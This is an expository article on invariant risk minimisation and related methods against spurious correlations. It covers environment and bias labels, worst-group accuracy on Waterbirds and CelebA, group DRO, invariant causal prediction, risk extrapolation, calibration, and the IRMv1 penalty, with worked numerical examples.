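# Invariant risk minimisation and learning stable features without bias labels

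## Spurious correlations, environments and the labels a method may use

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for training predictive models on data from several sources, such as hospitals or countries, so that the model relies only on patterns that hold in all of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. It is part of a wider effort to counter spurious correlations, which are patterns that improve a model's predictions on its training data but make them worse elsewhere. Many remedies require a person to label each example according to whether the spurious cue appears in it. IRM needs only a record of which source each example came from, and some later methods try to work without that record.

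### Why ordinary training absorbs the background

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, say a photograph, and returns a guess at its label $y$. A loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how bad the guess is. The risk of $f$ is its expected loss on some source of data. The literature calls such a source an environment: a country, a hospital, a year, any condition of data collection with its own distribution over inputs and labels. In environment $e$ the risk is

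$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\right].$$

Nobody can compute this expectation exactly from a finite sample. The ordinary practice, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), is to pool all $n$ training examples and pick the function with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat f_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_f \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}.$$

The loss in this formula can be low even when a model relies on spurious correlations. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying the background. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

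Suppose the pictures come from two countries. In one, 80% of the cows stand on grass; in the other, 90% do. The landscape is a spurious feature because its relation to the label changes between these environments. The animal's shape is a stable feature because cows have the same shape in both countries.

An example shows how strongly the pooled data favour the landscape. Apart from the 80% and 90% of cows that stand on grass in the two countries, its numbers are illustrative. Suppose each country supplies the same number of pictures, half of them of cows, and camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass. Suppose also that the network reads the animal's shape correctly in 80% of pictures in either country, independently of the landscape. In the pooled data, the landscape then indicates the right animal in 85% of pictures and the shape in 80%. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the best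 predictor adds the log-odds of the two cues, which are $\ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$ for the landscape and $\ln(0.80/0.20) \approx 1.39$ for the shape, so it follows the landscape whenever the cues disagree. In a third country where only 10% of cows stand on grass and 10% of camels on sand, its accuracy drops to 10%, although shape alone would still give 80%.

A clearer view of the animal makes the landscape redundant only if shape is then never wrong. If shape were right 95% of the time, its log-odds of 2.94 would determine every guess, but the landscape would keep its weight of 1.73 and still shift the model's confidence.

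That last case matters because people label most photographs of animals correctly, and a large network might in principle do the same. Arjovsky and colleagues grant that ERM works best when some function the model can represent makes no errors. But they argue that a large network can fit its training set in many ways, and that training tends towards the simplest. Spurious cues such as green texture are often simpler to detect than the object itself, such as the outline of a cow.

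Shuffling data, a common practice, also removes the evidence that the landscape is an unreliable cue. Most learning theory assumes that training and test examples come independently from one distribution, so practitioners shuffle their data to make this true. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The original NIST data came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets held similar blends of writers. Shuffling the cow pictures from the two countries in the same way gives one dataset in which 85% of the cows stand on grass. Nobody can tell from this dataset whether the countries had 80% and 90% or 85% each, and splitting it at random gives two halves with about 85% each. The difference between 80% and 90% was the only sign in the data that grass is an unreliable cue,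 so IRM starts from data that someone has kept separate by environment.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

A second line of research describes the same failure without using environments. It starts from a known spurious attribute, such as the background, and divides the data into groups, one for each combination of class and attribute. Cows on grass form one group and cows on sand another. An environment is usually a mixture of groups. Both countries, for example, contain all four groups, but in different proportions.

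The best-known test of this kind is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The validation set, used to choose settings, and the test set split each class equally between the two backgrounds, so that they contain enough pictures of the combinations that are rare in training to measure accuracy on them.

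LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) give the training counts in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A rule that looked only at the background would classify 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures correctly, which is 95%, and would get every picture in the two small groups wrong. Average accuracy hides such a failure, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

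$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g}\; \Pr\left(f(X) = Y \mid G = g\right).$$

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds with ERM, and it classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On test pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3% but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The network had fitted the exceptions without learning enough from them to recognise new ones reliably. This failure barely lowers the average, because the researchers weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set, so a model can misclassify 40% of them and lose less than half a percentage point.

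Waterbirds is artificial, but the pattern also appears in photographs that were not assembled to produce it. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious attribute is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. ERM reached 94.8% accuracy on average on CelebA, but 41.1% on the worst group.

Worst-group accuracy remains the usual measure. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports it alongside average accuracy and uses it to choose training settings. On Waterbirds, the ERM baseline is 60.0% for Sagawa and colleagues, 69.1% for Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *Change is Hard*, a comparison of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, and 81.9% for LaBonte and colleagues, who balanced the classes and also trained on the held-out images. A gain over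 ERM therefore means little unless both numbers come from the same experiment. LaBonte and colleagues also note that some of the bird labels are wrong.

A good score also doesn't reliably carry over to other data. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another. In the 2025 paper, most of the methods compared lost worst-group accuracy when the mix of species inside the minority group of Waterbirds was changed. Worst-group accuracy also covers only one kind of error. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of their positive predictions for some class were false, which would be a serious defect in medical diagnosis.

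### Four levels of supervision

Methods against spurious correlations differ mainly in which labels the data must have before training. A bias label records an example's spurious attribute, such as "grass". An environment label records where the example came from, such as "country A". The table shows what a dataset would contain about four pictures at each level of supervision.

| Picture | Bias labels on all training data | Bias labels on validation data only | Environment labels only | No labels beyond the class |
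|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: cow on grass, country A | cow, grass | cow | cow, country A | cow |
| Training: cow on a beach, country B | cow, sand | cow | cow, country B | cow |
| Training: camel on grass, country B | camel, grass | camel | camel, country B | camel |
| Validation: camel in the desert, country A | camel, sand | camel, sand | camel, country A | camel |

With bias labels on all the training data, a method can work on the groups directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues studied, replaces the average loss of ERM with the loss of the worst-off group:

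$$\hat f_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_f \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. When they stopped training early, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.0% with group DRO and 6.7% with ERM. The labels were not enough by themselves. Networks trained until they fitted CelebA perfectly reached 41.1% on the worst group under either objective, because once every training loss is near zero the worst group's loss is near zero as well, and the maximum in the formula has nothing left to correct. Dependence on such labels is still common. In a comparison from April 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, all but one of the correction methods need group labels.

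This level is demanding because someone must first know that the background is the problem and then annotate the backgrounds. LaBonte and colleagues point out that the groups are often unknown in advance, or hard to annotate because of cost, privacy or fairness concerns.

Some methods use bias labels only on a small validation set, which takes less labelling than annotating the training data. They usually use these labels to choose among trained models, keeping the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation images. *Just Train Twice* (2021), for example, trains without group labels but uses a few to make this choice. Other methods fit part of the model to the labelled images. Deep feature reweighting trains a network by ERM and then retrains only its last layer on a held-out set with equal numbers of images from each group.

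Unlike an attribute label, an environment label such as "country B" does not record whether the background is grass or sand, and whoever assigned it need not have suspected that landscape mattered. Environment labels often already exist as a by-product of collecting the data, but they are useful only if the spurious correlation differs between environments. The benchmark by Yang and colleagues has no category for them. It separates three cases, in which attributes are known in both training and validation data, in validation data only, or in neither. The table of results for the last case omits IRM.

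Much of the confusion about IRM comes from treating environment labels and bias labels as the same thing. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) uses "domains", "environments" and "groups" interchangeably, which does little harm within that paper. But the difference matters for Waterbirds, which has no ready-made environments. Anyone who wants to run IRM on it has to create them first, and if they do so by using the known backgrounds to sort the pictures, they have used bias labels. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) lists group DRO among the methods that use group labels, and lists IRM separately as a method for several source environments.

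At the last level, both the training and validation data are labelled only with the class of each picture. Yang and colleagues call this the hardest and most realistic setting. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) and *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) both address it, and try to replace the bias labels that earlier methods used to choose a model.

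Results at this level can overstate how well a method works without labels if the data carry the missing information in another form. LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network on held-out pictures, balancing only the classes and using no group labels, even to choose the model. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.6%, slightly above the 90.7% they list for group DRO with all its labels. On CelebA the same procedure gave 73.7%, against 90.6% for group DRO. The difference is probably due to how Waterbirds was built. Its held-out pictures show each class equally often on land and on water, so retraining on them removes most of the correlation even without group labels. The CelebA validation set is as skewed as the training set.

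IRM in its original form needs environment labels but no bias labels, so "without bias labels" covers two different situations. If the data are still separated by source, a method can compare the 80% source with the 90% source. If the sources have been pooled, only the combined figure of 85% is available, and the method needs a substitute for that comparison. It can, for instance, split the data according to the errors of a model that relies on the landscape, a step known as environment inference.

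Real datasets often fall somewhere between these two. Creager and colleagues observe that there may be plenty of side information, such as device or department numbers, but no clear way to define environments from it. For example, a hospital can store the scanner, ward and date of every X-ray, and it may still be unclear which of the three to split on.

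## What it means for a feature to be invariant

Once someone has sorted the data into environments, IRM keeps features only if the best way to predict the label from them is the same in every environment.

### One classifier for every environment

Arjovsky and colleagues split a model into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, such as a description of an animal's shape, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. By their definition, $\Phi$ elicits an invariant predictor across a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ if a single $w$ is optimal in all of them:

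$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } e \in \mathcal{E}.$$

The minimum is over all classifiers that take these features as input. So $w$ must be the best classifier for these features in each environment separately, not just a good compromise between environments.

For the two most common losses the condition takes a simpler form. Under squared loss, the best prediction for all inputs with features $h$ is their average label, $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h]$. If the label is 0 or 1, this average is the probability of a 1, which is also the best prediction under cross-entropy, the usual logarithmic loss for classification. One classifier can therefore be optimal in environments $e$ and $e'$ only if

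$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every $h$ that occurs in both. In the example of cows and camels, 80% of the pictures with grass show a cow in one country and 90% in the other, so the landscape fails. The shape indicates the right animal 80% of the time in both countries, so it passes.

The invariance condition requires only that the average label for a given feature value be the same in every environment. The labels may vary more around that average in one environment than in another. IRM differs from several competing methods in allowing this unequal noise.

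The condition covers only values that occur in both environments, which leaves a loophole. Suppose every X-ray from one hospital carries a mark that no other hospital uses. A representation that includes the mark never takes the same value in that hospital as in any other, so there is nothing to compare, and a flexible $w$ can apply a different rule in each. Arjovsky and colleagues assume a linear $w$, which limits this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because $\Phi$ can still be very flexible.

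### The origin in causal inference

The idea comes from a method for finding causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, considered a target $Y$ and a list of measured variables that might influence it. Suppose that experiments or changes of circumstance disturb those variables but leave alone the mechanism that produces $Y$. The relation between $Y$ and its direct causes then stays the same throughout, while its relation to other variables may change. In the linear case, a set of variables $S$ is a candidate for the set of causes if

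$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma + \varepsilon^e,$$

where the coefficients $\gamma$ are zero outside $S$, and the noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of the variables in $S$ and has the same distribution in every environment.

Their procedure, invariant causal prediction, tests this condition for every subset of the variables, discards the subsets that fail, and returns the variables common to all the remaining subsets. In the faster of their two tests, a researcher fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted values, have the same mean and variance in each environment.

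Taking the intersection gives a guarantee against false discoveries. The set of true causes $S^*$ passes its own test with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen error rate. Whenever it passes, the intersection cannot contain anything outside it. Hence

$$\Pr(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

The method is therefore conservative. With a single environment, even the empty set satisfies the condition, so the method normally returns no causes.

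Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more when researchers had knocked out other genes than when they had not, so the empty set failed. Once the analysis accounted for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so YPL273W alone is a possible explanation.

Searching through subsets of variables is harder with photographs, because the number of subsets doubles with each added variable and exceeds a million at 20, and a photograph has many thousands of pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues add that causal relationships presumably hold between the things in a picture, not between its pixels. IRM therefore learns a representation instead of choosing among given variables. It requires the average label for each value of that representation to be the same across environments,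 whereas invariant causal prediction requires the noise to have the same distribution.

### A worked example

Arjovsky and colleagues show the difference between a stable and a spurious feature with three variables:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, s), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, s), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(0, s)$ is normal noise with mean 0 and variance $s$. The task is to predict $Y$ from its cause $X_1$ and its effect $X_2$. For example, $X_1$ could be rainfall, $Y$ the level of a river and $X_2$ the reading of a gauge. The two training environments have $s = 10$ and $s = 20$.

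A least-squares regression can use $X_1$, $X_2$ or both. With $X_2$ alone, the coefficient is $2s/(2s+1)$, the covariance of $X_2$ and $Y$ divided by the variance of $X_2$. With both, $X_1$ gives an estimate of $Y$ with error variance $s$, and $X_2$ gives one with error variance 1. The best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its error variance, so the coefficients are $1/(s+1)$ on $X_1$ and $s/(s+1)$ on $X_2$.

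| Variables used | Coefficients, $s=10$ | Coefficients, $s=20$ | Mean squared error, $s=10$ and $s=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 and 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficient in both environments, but it is also by far the least accurate. ERM, trained on equal amounts of data from each environment, gives coefficients of 0.0625 and 0.9375, so it relies almost entirely on the gauge.

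ERM is right to rely on $X_2$ within the training range. If $s$ always lies between 10 and 20 and the gauge always works, dropping $X_2$ multiplies the error by ten or more for no benefit. The case for $X_1$ depends on what happens outside that range. At $s = 0.1$, the ERM predictor has a mean squared error of 0.88, against 0.1 for $X_1$ alone. If the gauge sticks at 1,000, ERM predicts a river level of about 940, while the prediction from rainfall is unaffected.

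### Other quantities one could hold constant

In the keynote lecture *Learning Representation with Causal Invariance*, Bottou (2019) distinguished this criterion from earlier work on statistical robustness and adversarial objectives. Those approaches, and some later ones, also compare environments, but they hold a different quantity constant or control only the worst loss. The same example shows how much the choice of criterion matters.

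| Quantity compared between $s=10$ and $s=20$ | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the expected label on the feature (invariance) | 1 and 1 | 0.952 and 0.976 |
| Variance of the feature | 10 and 20 | 21 and 41 |
| Variance of the feature among cases with the same $Y$ | 5 and 10 | 1 and 1 |
| Mean squared error when the feature itself serves as the prediction | 10 and 20 | 1 and 1 |

Many domain adaptation methods look for features whose distribution is the same in every environment. They usually use labelled data from one environment and unlabelled data from the environment where the model will be used. In the example, requiring the same distribution rules out $X_1$, whose variance doubles, and every nonzero linear combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$. It also allows some unstable features. The sign of $X_1$ has the same distribution in both environments, since it is positive half the time,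 but the average $Y$ when $X_1$ is positive is 2.5 in the first environment and 3.6 in the second.

Matching features across environments can do harm when the mix of labels changes. Arjovsky and colleagues consider a source environment where half the labels are positive and a target where 90% are. Matched features force the model to predict "positive" equally often in both. Arjovsky and colleagues give 20% as the best possible accuracy in the target, but the correct limit is 60%, because if half the predictions are positive and 90% of the labels are, at least 40% of the predictions are wrong. Even so, a classifier trained on the source without matching would do better in their example.

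Matching feature distributions is the better notion when the environments differ in something irrelevant to the label, such as the brightness of a scanner, and the mix of labels stays the same. It uses unlabelled target images, which IRM does not. It also brings the features of the two environments into the same range, whereas invariance places no constraint on feature values that never occurred in training.

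A variant matches the distribution of features across environments separately for each label. It gives the wrong answer on the example because, among cases with the same $Y$, the gauge reading has variance 1 in both environments, so the variant accepts this spurious variable and rejects the cause. The variant suits problems in which the label produces the features, such as Colored MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues made this dataset by tinting the MNIST digits red or green, so that colour predicts the label more reliably in some environments than in others. The digit shapes that go with each label have the same distribution in every environment, and Arjovsky and colleagues accept that matching given the label could in principle solve the task as well as IRM. They also show that it would fail if the mix of digits changed.

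Invariant causal prediction also fails on this example, because it requires the residuals to have the same distribution in every environment. The regression on $X_1$ leaves residuals with variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The empty set does not qualify because the variance of $Y$ changes from 20 to 40, and the two regressions that use $X_2$ do not qualify because their coefficients change. With enough data, the method rejects all four subsets.

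The method works on a slightly modified version of the example. Let the noise in $Y$ have variance 10 in both environments, while the variance of $X_1$ rises from 10 to 20 and that of the noise in $X_2$ from 1 to 2. Now $X_1$ is the only subset that passes, and the method identifies it as the cause. For a problem with a few meaningful variables and steady noise, this method is the better tool because it bounds the probability of identifying a false cause.

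### Worst-case risk and equal risk

Group DRO, applied to environments instead of groups, minimises the risk in the worst environment and does not require anything to be constant across them. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, its solution is a stationary point of a weighted average of the environments' risks. In a linear problem such as Example 1, this amounts to ERM with the environments weighted differently. For any linear predictor in the example, the risk is at least as high at $s = 20$ as at $s = 10$, so group DRO puts all the weight on the second environment. The resulting coefficients are 0.048 on $X_1$ and 0.952 on $X_2$, so it relies on the gauge slightly more than ERM does. Some versions subtract a baseline from each risk so that a noisy environment doesn't dominate. With the variance of $Y$ as the baseline, all the weight moves to the first environment,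 but the coefficient on $X_2$ is still 0.909, the lowest that any weighting of the two environments can give.

Group DRO needs bias labels to remove a spurious correlation because it can only reweight the groups it is given. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% do in another, any mixture of the two countries has between 80% and 90% of its cows on grass. But if the data are divided into groups by animal and background, a mixture can give cows on sand as much weight as cows on grass, and the correlation disappears. Group DRO is the better choice when the test data are a new mixture of known groups, as on Waterbirds. It does not require any relationship to be stable across environments.

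Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, extended group DRO beyond such mixtures. Their method, risk extrapolation (REx), assumes that future environments will differ in the same directions as the training environments, but more strongly. It allows the weights on the risks to be negative:

$$\max_{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1,\; \lambda_e \geq \lambda_{\min}} \sum_{e=1}^{m} \lambda_e R^e(f) = (1 - m\lambda_{\min}) \max_e R^e(f) + \lambda_{\min} \sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(f).$$

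With $\lambda_{\min} = 0$ this is group DRO. With two environments and $\lambda_{\min} = -1$, it is twice the higher risk minus the lower one, so a model can improve its score by doing worse in its better environment. As $\lambda_{\min}$ becomes more negative, the objective forces the risks towards equality. Krueger and colleagues found a simpler version more stable in practice, which adds a penalty on the variance of the risks:

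$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(f) + \beta \operatorname{Var}\left(R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\right).$$

Equal risk can expose a spurious feature because a model that uses one usually does better where the correlation is stronger. But risk also depends on how noisy the labels are. A linear predictor with coefficients $a$ and $b$ in Example 1 has risk

$$R^e = s\left[(a+b-1)^2 + (b-1)^2\right] + b^2.$$

This risk is the same for both values of $s$ only if the bracket is zero, which requires $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. So the only linear predictor with equal risk copies the gauge. In the modified example, where the noise in $Y$ is fixed, the only such predictor is the regression on $X_1$. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on noise, and in their tests on simulated data of this type, REx performed poorly when the noise in the label differed between environments.

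Their theory assumes that the noise level is the same in every environment for the same reason. They prove that in a linear system, a predictor with equal risk across environments recovers the true causal coefficients if the environments include three distinct interventions on every input variable.

REx has an advantage under covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels does not. The complete input is already invariant in this case, so requiring invariance rules out no features. A model too small to learn everything will fit common inputs better than rare ones, and it will do badly if the rare ones become common. REx pushes the model to improve in whichever environment has the higher risk.

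Krueger and colleagues built three versions of Colored MNIST in which the training environments also differed in their mix of classes, digits or shades of colour. REx did better than IRM on all three. They then tried 340 random settings at each level of imbalance. When the imbalance was severe, no setting of IRM did better than chance. REx did better than chance in only 4.4% of trials for classes, 23.7% for digits and 2.0% for colours, so it was also unreliable, though less fragile than IRM.

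### Calibration and fairness

Invariance can be understood in practice through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.9, 90% turn out positive. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) considers a hypothetical classifier for which 85% of these cases are positive in one hospital and 95% in another. The features behind the score then relate differently to the outcome in the two hospitals, which suggests that the classifier relies on something unstable.

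They make the connection exact by treating the output $f(X)$ as a representation consisting of one number. If $f$ is calibrated in every environment, then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X) = \alpha, E = e] = \alpha \quad \text{for all } e,$$

and the average label at each score is the same everywhere, so $f$ is invariant. Conversely, suppose that the average label at each score is the same in all environments but differs from the score. Replacing each score by that common average makes the classifier calibrated everywhere, without raising its squared error in any of them. For data that follow a linear model with normal noise, Wald and colleagues prove that calibration across enough sufficiently varied environments forces the weights on spurious features to zero.

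Calibration errors can be small even when a model relies heavily on a spurious feature. When the ERM predictor in Example 1 outputs 10, the average $Y$ is 9.85 in the first environment and 10.08 in the second. An analyst would need a lot of data to notice this gap, yet the model fails completely when the gauge sticks. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) keeps the link to calibration but broadens the requirement. It uses an extended form of multicalibration, which requires calibration within many subgroups at once, and so far applies it to regression.

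Fairness researchers arrived at the same condition, with demographic groups in place of environments. A risk score satisfies group sufficiency if people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. Creager and colleagues point out that this is the invariance condition with the score as the representation. Two of the rival notions of invariance also have counterparts in fairness. Matching feature distributions across environments corresponds to demographic parity, under which predictions are independent of group. Matching those distributions among examples with the same label corresponds to equal opportunity, under which predictions are independent of group among people with the same outcome.

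These fairness criteria can conflict, just as the notions of stability do in Example 1. Creager and colleagues cite Chouldechova (2017), who showed that equal calibration across groups is often incompatible with demographic parity. They also cite Liu and colleagues (2019), who found that ERM with certain convex losses tends towards group sufficiency without any added constraint. The ERM predictor in Example 1 is nearly calibrated, which fits that finding, but the example also shows that approximate sufficiency on the training environments gives little protection in other environments.

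### Whether invariant means causal

Arjovsky and colleagues claim that, across all environments that valid interventions can produce, a predictor is invariant if and only if it uses just the direct causes of $Y$, and that such a predictor also has the lowest possible worst-case risk. A valid intervention may replace the equations of the other variables. It may also change the noise in $Y$ within limits, but it must leave the expected value of $Y$ given its direct causes unchanged and must not create a causal loop. In Example 1, such interventions can set the gauge to any value, so no predictor that depends on $X_2$ is invariant.

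The claim concerns every possible intervention, but a real dataset contains only a few environments, and invariance across those is a much weaker property. In Example 1, $Y$ averages zero in both training environments, so a model that ignores its input and always predicts zero is invariant across them. Its mean squared error is 20 in one and 40 in the other. An intervention that fixed $X_1$ at 5 would break this invariance, because $Y$ would then average 5, but neither training environment contains such an intervention. IRM therefore looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest risk. In support, Krueger and colleagues cite Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), who show that, under fairly general assumptions, the stable representation that carries the most information about the label also solves the worst-case problem.

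An effect of the label can also be invariant. Wald and colleagues give the example of predicting lung cancer. Smoking is a cause, an infection visible on a chest X-ray is a symptom, and a mark that a technician puts on the film is a spurious feature because the practice varies by hospital. Suppose that in every hospital 10% of patients have cancer, and the symptom appears in 80% of those patients and 10% of the others. Then 47% of patients with the symptom have cancer in every hospital, so the symptom is invariant even though it doesn't cause cancer.

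This depends on the share of patients with cancer. If it is 30% in a second hospital, 77% of the patients with the symptom there have the disease, and no single classifier based on the symptom is optimal in both. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, derive the general condition from Bayes' rule. With two classes, and with $\pi_e$ for the share of positive labels in environment $e$, the odds that an input $x$ has a positive label are

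$$\frac{\pi_e}{1-\pi_e} \cdot \frac{p(x \mid Y=1)}{p(x \mid Y=0)}.$$

In an anti-causal task, where the label produces the input, the distribution of inputs within each class may be stable, but the best prediction still changes with the class proportion $\pi_e$. IRM was tested on such a task, sorting film plots into thrillers and romances, with the two genres kept equally common throughout. It did better than ERM on test data where the misleading cue was reversed, for all three kinds of cue tested. The conclusion is limited to stable class proportions.

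If class proportions change, adding the cause of the change as a feature can restore invariance. Suppose the second hospital has more cancer only because more of its patients smoke. The symptom then indicates the same risk in both hospitals among smokers, and likewise among non-smokers. A classifier that uses both smoking and the symptom is invariant, even though the symptom is an effect of cancer.

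A stable causal mechanism doesn't guarantee an invariant predictor. Grunenwald and colleagues describe a hidden cause of the label that becomes more common in one environment. Its influence on the label is unchanged, but the model's input includes only a proxy for it. The same proxy value now goes with a different probability of the label, so the best predictor from the observed features changes.

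The direction of causation is often debatable. In a dialogue by Arjovsky and colleagues, one student argues that labelling photographs is a causal task, because annotators look at the pixels and then choose a label. If annotators everywhere label the same way, the relation between pixels and labels is already stable and ERM has a good chance of succeeding. The other student replies that an X-ray labelled with a biopsy result is different, since the label does not come from the image. Arjovsky and colleagues also argue that some invariant laws have no clear causal direction. The ideal gas law holds across experiments, but it doesn't establish whether pressure causes volume or the reverse.

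The distinction between causal and invariant features may not matter for prediction. Krueger and colleagues note that invariant prediction can use non-causal relationships, but that choosing an intervention requires a causal model. For example, a hospital with a stable rate of lung cancer can use an infection seen on an X-ray to predict the cancer, but clearing up the infection would not cure the cancer.

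## The IRM objective and its practical form

Since even a model that always outputs zero is invariant in the example with rainfall and a river gauge, IRM looks for the most accurate predictor among the invariant ones. Arjovsky and colleagues write this as a constrained problem over the set of training environments, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) = \min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

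The problem has two levels. The outer level chooses $\Phi$ and $w$ to lower the total risk. The inner level finds the best classifier for $\Phi$ in every environment to check the constraint. A neural network changes $\Phi$ at every training step, so solving the inner problems exactly each time would be very slow. The constraint also doesn't distinguish a nearly invariant representation from one that is far from invariant, so it gives training no direction for improvement. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty that needs only one derivative per environment, and call the result IRMv1.

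### From a constraint to a penalty

They start by adding to each risk a term $\mathbb{D}$ that measures how far $w$ is from optimal in that environment:

$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \left[ R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e) \right].$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and invariance. At $\lambda = 0$, the objective is ERM with equally weighted environments. The penalty $\mathbb{D}$ is difficult to choose because it has to be smooth enough for gradient descent to reduce it.

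With squared loss and a linear classifier, the best classifier in environment $e$ has a formula:

$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\right]^{-1} \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\right].$$

The obvious penalty is the squared distance $\|w - w^e_\Phi\|^2$, but it fails on the rainfall example. Suppose $\Phi$ passes on the rainfall $X_1$ unchanged and multiplies the gauge reading $X_2$ by a number $c$. Let $w = (1, 0)$, which uses the rainfall only. This classifier is optimal in both environments only if $c = 0$, so that the gauge reading is gone. For any other $c$ the best coefficients are $1/(s+1)$ and $s/((s+1)c)$, and the squared distance is

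$$\left(\frac{s}{s+1}\right)^2 \left(1 + \frac{1}{c^2}\right).$$

When $c$ shrinks the gauge reading, the regression makes up for it with a larger coefficient, so the reading still affects the prediction. The penalty therefore grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero and drops to zero only at $c = 0$, which means gradient descent would move away from the right answer.

The trouble comes from the matrix inverse, so Arjovsky and colleagues multiply it away. The best classifier satisfies the normal equations of least squares, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]w = \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$, and their second penalty measures how badly $w$ violates them:

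$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}(w, \Phi, e) = \left\| \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\right] w - \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\right] \right\|^2.$$

In the example this equals $c^2s^2$, a smooth quadratic in $c$ with its minimum at $c = 0$. The table compares the two penalties in the environment with $s = 10$.

| Multiplier $c$ on the gauge reading | Squared distance between classifiers | Violation of the normal equations |
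|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Arjovsky and colleagues write that the distance penalty also approaches zero as $c$ becomes very large. With these coefficients the limit is 0.83 instead of zero, but the penalty still falls as $c$ grows, which is the wrong direction.

The second penalty also has a flaw. Multiplying every feature by 0.01 and the classifier by 100 leaves all the predictions unchanged but reduces $\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$ by a factor of 10,000. Training could drive the penalty towards zero this way without making the model any more invariant. The remedy is to fix $w$ in advance at some nonzero value and train only $\Phi$. This loses no generality, because $\Phi$ can absorb any rescaling or other invertible change of the features.

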